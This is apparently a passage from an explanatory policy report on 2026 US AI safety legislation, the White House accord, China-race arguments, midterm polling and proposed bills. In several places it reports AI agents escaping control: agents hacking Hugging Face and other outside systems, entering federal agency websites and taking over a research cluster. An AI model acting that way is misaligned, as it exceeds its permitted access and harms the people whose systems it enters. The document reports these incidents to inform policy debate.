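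The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar wanted government experts involved, while Republicans generally stressed the industry's role in any federal standard. State laws were probably another obstacle. Cruz wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, while Cantwell opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Cantwell was not part of the talks, but the bill would have needed about 60 votes in the Senate, including votes from a good number of Democrats who shared her view.

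Republican senators had little reason to risk voting for the bill. Trump was calling the alarm over AI a hoax, and their votes might have angered him without producing a law. Several of them told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15. John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's deputy, saw no proposal close to a vote. Thune thought his bill was the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would gain support.

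Many Democrats also had a reason to wait. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that a broad group of them preferred to legislate after the election, when they might have more control over the result. Asked then whether Congress could pass something in 2026, Cantwell answered, "It's June." But it would be unfair to blame the failure only on Democrats' wish to wait, since Klobuchar was negotiating in September and Warner wanted a law by the end of the year.

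A few senators tried smaller bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to require a kill switch controlled by companies, not the government. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterward too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

### The AI Safety Board bill

Warner had his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, as the bill's sponsors. On the morning the talks' failure became public, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a bill passes immediately, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. The bill was so new that it did not yet have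 a number.

The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would also have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

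The 45 days would have been a legal minimum, whereas the White House's testing framework sets a maximum of 30 days and lets companies refuse to take part. News accounts of Warner's bill mention no power to veto a release, but enforceable standards could have had much the same effect if they made it unlawful to release a model that failed them.

The bill also had two weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack makes obvious. The board's access depended on a planned release, so it might never have covered a research prototype like the main model in the attack. Companies would also have had 30 days to report an escaped agent, which is a long time. The shorter deadline would have applied only if the incident threatened national security, and the company would presumably have been the first to judge that.

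Cruz objected, which ended the attempt. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint about haste was fair, since Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator without a hearing, just before members left to campaign. His objection to closed lawmaking was much weaker, because his own draft was secret and he was negotiating it without the top Democrat on his committee.

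Warner must have expected an objection, but his request forced a Republican to publicly oppose mandatory standards on the day Trump had lunch with the executives whose companies the standards would bind. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

During the debate, Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. There was some evidence that week that a company might. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reported that OpenAI had just canceled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Sam Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the New York Times reported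 the same day that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI canceled the release after a summer of embarrassment and investigations, so it is hard to know whether it would have done so without them.

### Six signatures on one page

The White House lunch produced a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's absence from the signatories was notable because it had agreed in May to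 let CAISI test its models.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company made four commitments, all of which left much to the company's own judgment.

| The company will | The company still decides |
|---|---|
| Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run and which results are too dangerous |
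| Have an internal team check that these controls work and fix any problems | How large the team is and whether it can stop a project |
| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire, what to show them and whether to publish the findings |
| Have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems | How quickly to act and whether to tell the government |

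The accord improves on the June testing order in two ways. It applies during training, long before launch, and it directly addresses models that hack on their own initiative. Zuckerberg said the basic idea was to give the public confidence that the technology works "in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

The outside auditor, though, checks only whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether they are good enough. If a company designed its monitoring software to cover only the models it sells, an auditor could confirm that the software works as intended while agents in an unmonitored test were breaking into another company.

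The companies also did not agree on who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord sets no qualifications, doesn't define independence and provides no way to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be paid to assess them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) concludes that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigor. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the omissions are clear from the accord's text.

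Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The signers promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which could solve the problem or could produce standards that all six already satisfy. The meetings may also carry a legal risk, because customers had already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so a state may decide which auditors are qualified before the signers do.

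### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, the accord is not law, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. It includes no fines, no agreed way to decide whether a company has violated it, and no commitment to tell the public.

Suppose an auditor finds in 2027 that one of the six has stopped monitoring its agents during hacking tests because the monitoring slows them down. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. If the committee has real authority and its members worry about their reputations, that may be enough. If the committee does nothing, the auditor can complain again or resign. The company can then hire a more agreeable auditor and still say it is honoring the accord, and the other five signers and the government might never find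 out.

When a reporter asked Trump why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." If he believed a company had broken its promise, he could punish it through public criticism or an unrelated power such as an export control, or he could ignore the breach.

The promise could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had independent audits might face a claim for deceiving them. A hospital suing over an attack could argue that any careful developer would have the controls that six competitors called "critical to ensuring a safe future". Neither claim is certain to succeed, and only somebody who learns of the breach could bring one.

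The signers interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start. The text allows both readings, since it says that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. President Biden had brokered similar voluntary commitments in 2023, as Crowell & Moring note, and Congress never made them binding.

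The accord may be most useful to those who want a statute. Six companies have agreed in writing that they need outside audits whether or not the law requires them, and in December they accepted dates for hiring the auditors. It will be awkward for them to tell Congress that such audits are unworkable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If she is right, audits that rely on what a company chooses to show will become less informative each year.

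### The race with China

Opponents of binding rules mention China more than anything else. Trump said after the lunch that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", and he promised that day to "never stifle" the technology, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium or an attempt to "hyper-regulate" would mean losing the race. Their concern is serious, because auditing American models would do little to protect the country if China had models that could break into American power grids and the United States had nothing comparable to defend them with.

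How much a rule would shorten the American lead over China depends on what the rule delays. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and release a new model every three months. Under Warner's bill, each release might come up to 45 days late. These delays would not add up, because the companies could train the next model during the review. The American lead in released models would fall to about four and a half months and stay there. The loss would probably be smaller, since companies already test their models before release and could do so during the same 45 days.

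If China did not slow down too, a limit on training that made 12 months of progress take 13 would shrink the United States' six-month lead by about a month every year. The lead would be gone in six or seven years. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a slowdown or a halt than against testing before release.

Warner's bill, as reported, would have delayed only a model's release, and the company's researchers could have kept using the model in the meantime. An opponent could argue that a small delay might grow into a large one because AI now helps build its successors, but that would be a better objection to a rule that kept companies from using new models internally.

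Trump also said the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, a short review is less risky for it than for a country that is barely ahead. Some rules could even protect the lead. The security controls in Warner's bill might have made it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model's weights, and such a theft would reduce the US lead by far more than 45 days.

Many people who want to stay ahead of China, or who do not want a pause, still want rules. Thune has said that the country can have guardrails without losing its lead. Representative Brett Guthrie wants a kill switch but no moratorium. Warner considers talk of human extinction "over the top", and his bill would not have stopped development. He also wants the United States to work with China and other countries on safety, and suggested borrowing from Britain's protocols. Johnson answers calls for legislation by rejecting a moratorium,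 which addresses Bernie Sanders's position but not that of Thune, Guthrie or Warner.

### The powers the government already has

Trump's other main argument is that the law is already strong enough. He made this claim in his September 14 post, and after the lunch he added that the Justice Department and the FBI "automatically" provided regulation.

He has a point about the regulatory power. A president determined to supervise frontier AI could do a good deal without Congress by using the Defense Production Act and export controls like the one in June.

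But prosecutors and the FBI mostly act after a crime, and the June export control set no safety standard. None of these powers requires a company to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before selling it.

Existing powers also depend on the president's willingness to use them, and Trump has promised not to hold the industry back. He also wrote in the September 14 post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Even voters who think he fits that description might want a law that applies to his successors.

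### Who should write the rules

Johnson told CNN in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people building it. Common Dreams reported that he wanted any regulation to be a partnership with the companies. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's claim that the risks are a hoax. He suggested that the industry first work out how to regulate itself and that Congress then write some of the results into law.

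Johnson is surely right that Congress lacks the expertise, since few members could say how to test a model for hacking ability. But in such cases Congress usually sets a goal and has an agency work out the details. Warner's bill would have done this, and Cruz objected that it gave the agency too much authority. If Congress knows too little to write the standards and cannot trust an agency to write them, only the companies are left to do it.

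That would invite regulatory capture, because a government without its own experts can't tell whether a test the companies propose is too easy. Johnson's argument is therefore a better reason to pay for government evaluators than to leave the standards to the industry. Cruz's preference for judges doesn't solve the problem either, since a federal judge probably knows no more about frontier models than a senator does.

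AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, even though its members were not bankers or virologists. The White House was pressing for action in both cases, but in September 2026 the president was leading the opposition, and Johnson largely deferred to him.

### Hoaxes and incidents

The remaining argument is that the danger is mostly invented. Trump called it a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Huang had blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear, and at the time of the lunch he and Zuckerberg were still playing down the idea of runaway AI. Huang's view deserves attention because few people know the industry better, but he also sells the chips used to train frontier models, so a slowdown would probably cost him more than almost anyone else.

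Executives may exaggerate the danger of AI, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Anthropic told potential investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weaker evidence of sincere fear than it seems, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The break-ins are harder to dismiss. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before it knew whose agents were responsible. The weekend before the lunch, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies. Huang himself signed a commitment to keep models from hacking and to let an outside auditor check compliance.

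## The 2026 midterm elections and the plans for the next Congress

On November 3, five weeks after the Senate talks stalled, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. By December 1, the party had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups claimed a mandate in a letter to the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, saying voters had "expressed enthusiasm for stronger guardrails". Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups wanted committee chairs who would support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's political committees. Voters were clearly unhappy about AI, but many were thinking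 about data centers.

### What people voted on

In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) also reports that 76% would oppose a new data center in their community. Because the question combined AI with data centers, voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer.

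CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll, but not the most crucial issue. A major factor does not necessarily decide a vote, and CBS News attributed the Democratic victory mainly to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump. The exit polls do not support the view of one investment analyst, who told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

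Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centers, more than half of which were in Ohio. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they polled in August opposed a data center in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A law on testing frontier models would not reduce the noise or water use of data centers.

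Still, the two concerns overlap. Most voters in the CBS exit poll thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose local data centers.

Congress found it easier to act on electricity costs than on frontier AI safety. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct federal regulators to protect households from the energy costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The main frontier safety bills were still in committee or in draft.

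### What people want done about the models

Three polls included more direct questions about AI. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, KSAT reported. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18. Both surveys took place soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when warnings of human extinction were widely reported. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

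| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast"; 27% "about right"; 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| AI Policy Institute | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required; 22% voluntary |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards; 21% ban |
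| AI Policy Institute | Whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% agree; 6% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | Federal national-security testing of the most capable models | 59% support; 23% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether states may regulate AI | 50% until Congress passes a law; 20% indefinitely; 16% not at all |

The question about required review is the most useful for Congress because it is about a specific mechanism and includes a real alternative. Its result also can't be a reaction to the summer's attacks. The 86% support for an off switch is less informative, since the question included no drawbacks and few people would object to being able to turn a machine off. Support was lower, at 59%, when the institute asked about national-security testing.

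The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in web panels, which are generally less reliable than randomly sampled panels like AP-NORC's. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people 60 or older, while the institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. Differences between the questions may explain some of this disagreement, but it is a good reason not to rely on any exact percentage.

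In the institute's last result, respondents rejected a ban on state rules while Congress does nothing. The institute presents this as a defeat for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but the 50% who would let states regulate until Congress acts may be content for a federal law to replace state laws afterward. None of the answer options described a federal minimum that states could exceed, which many Democrats now want.

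Some support for restricting AI may come from people who are worried about their jobs and whom a safety test would not satisfy. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

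Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet they favored slowing development down, and very few wanted to stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called competing with China a highly important goal for the government. A month of testing before release could probably satisfy people who want both safety and a lead over China, but a long halt could not unless China halted too.

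Democrats do not have much public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of it, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue.

### The votes a law would need

Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump could then veto it, and overriding the veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

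Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 60 votes are probably within reach, but that winning 67 might require weakening the rules until they were not especially useful. He wants to slow down the AI race, so he sets a high bar for what counts as useful. He sees signs of very large majorities for smaller measures, such as incident reporting, kill switches and whistleblower protections.

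Ted Cruz might supply some of the Republican votes. WFTV reported that after the election he said the parties were already talking about next year and he hoped they would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". In September, though, he had described that risk in terms of biological and nuclear threats, and had blocked Mark Warner's AI Safety Board for giving officials too much authority. An agreement with Cruz could easily omit rogue agents or leave the testing to industry.

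Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. Trump would have more reason to sign a bill that also protected children and held down electricity prices. But negotiators might keep those popular parts and drop the rules on frontier models. Many Democrats also oppose the framework's call for Congress to override some state laws.

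Another route is to attach AI provisions to a bill that the government needs, such as the annual defense bill. Wiblin would start with money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. A president has strong reasons not to veto such a bill, but Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

The president cannot veto a subpoena, so committee chairs could make company staff answer under oath. They could ask, for example, how OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters, a question the METR and Redwood review did not cover. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised. Several recent ones concern Nvidia's chips, Google's dealings with schools or the government's surveillance contractors, so model safety will have to compete for hearing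 time.

### The dispute over a new committee

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, withheld his endorsement in his party's Senate leadership race and wrote to both candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a select committee on AI. He also wanted the winner to have a "day one plan for responsible regulation". He said that Democrats had formed a working group on AI three years earlier and that people had the impression they had done nothing since.

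Van Hollen backed a joint committee of members from both chambers. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Schumer, who had not said whether he supported the idea. His spokeswoman had said he was developing an AI agenda with the incoming heads of existing committees, which suggests he may not need a new committee.

Those committee heads were unenthusiastic. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the health and labor committee, said AI had to be a priority however the Senate handled it. Cruz, who still chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his and other committees "makes no sense".

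The House has the same dispute. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. In November, some incoming committee leaders were trying to protect their jurisdictions by lobbying against one, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

Hickenlooper has a point about the number of committees. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight in the House, so its sponsors had to break it into pieces. But select committees often can only investigate and recommend. If the proposed one couldn't write bills, it would spend months hiring staff and then send its proposals back to the same chairs. It would be more useful for investigating a complicated incident that falls under several committees.

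The current chairs' plans matter more if their party keeps control. If Democrats win the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, is in line to succeed Cruz. According to Crowell & Moring, her policy framework would require developers to promptly report loss of control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement.

### The SAFE AI Act and a competing bill

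On November 19, the day Lori Trahan outlined her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and it would bring in outsiders to check their work. Warner has used the same short name for a different proposal.

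*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The act would set minimum protections that states could strengthen. Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Her support is notable because the White House had helped defeat a frontier safety bill in Utah in February.

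This is close to what Trahan now proposes, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted a floor by December 1. Maloy's support shows that at least one House Republican will accept one. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text and had yet to make the hardest choices, including how independent the outside checkers must be and how soon a judge would review an emergency order. Two similar bills could also divide supporters unless their sponsors combine them.

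Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

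That would turn the voluntary review in Trump's June order into something close to licensing. It would also have the NSA judge models it wants to use. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is a fair point about classified threats.

Some newly elected Democrats want much stronger guardrails. Abdul El-Sayed, senator-elect from Michigan, would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and won a House seat, favors independently verified safety standards backed by fines.

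### A caucus for the next incident

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also launched on November 19. Beyer leads it with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members other than the leaders. Including the three leaders, the caucus has 29 members. Eight are Republicans, and three of those represent Utah.

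The caucus plans to endorse bills, brief congressional offices and respond quickly to AI incidents. After a serious incident, it would bring together developers, technical experts and government officials to tell members what happened and suggest policy responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). Such a briefing in July could have given members an account of the Hugging Face attack weeks before the outside review appeared.

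A caucus is an informal group and cannot compel anyone to attend or produce records. If a company declined, a committee would have to issue a subpoena.

The members may also struggle to agree on a response. They include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Obernolte, who has sought a single national standard. Whitesides called doing nothing or banning AI altogether a false choice. Wiblin thinks it may take another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, to win enough votes to override Trump. If he is right, the caucus will be most useful by agreeing on a bill before that happens.

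### The session before January

Congress has a few weeks left to act before Democrats take over. The annual defense bill is the bill most likely to include AI legislation, but the main AI effort in that bill concerns export controls on chips, which both Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries support.

Ted Lieu wants the House to pass his AI Kill Switch Act in the same weeks, but on November 26 the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18, so he will help set the majority's agenda in January. He is also drafting a bill that would set requirements for testing, audits and disclosure and let states adopt stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

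Senate appropriators are seeking more money and staffing protections for CISA, which is part of the department that would enforce Lieu's kill switch rules. Bills that do not become law before this Congress ends will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
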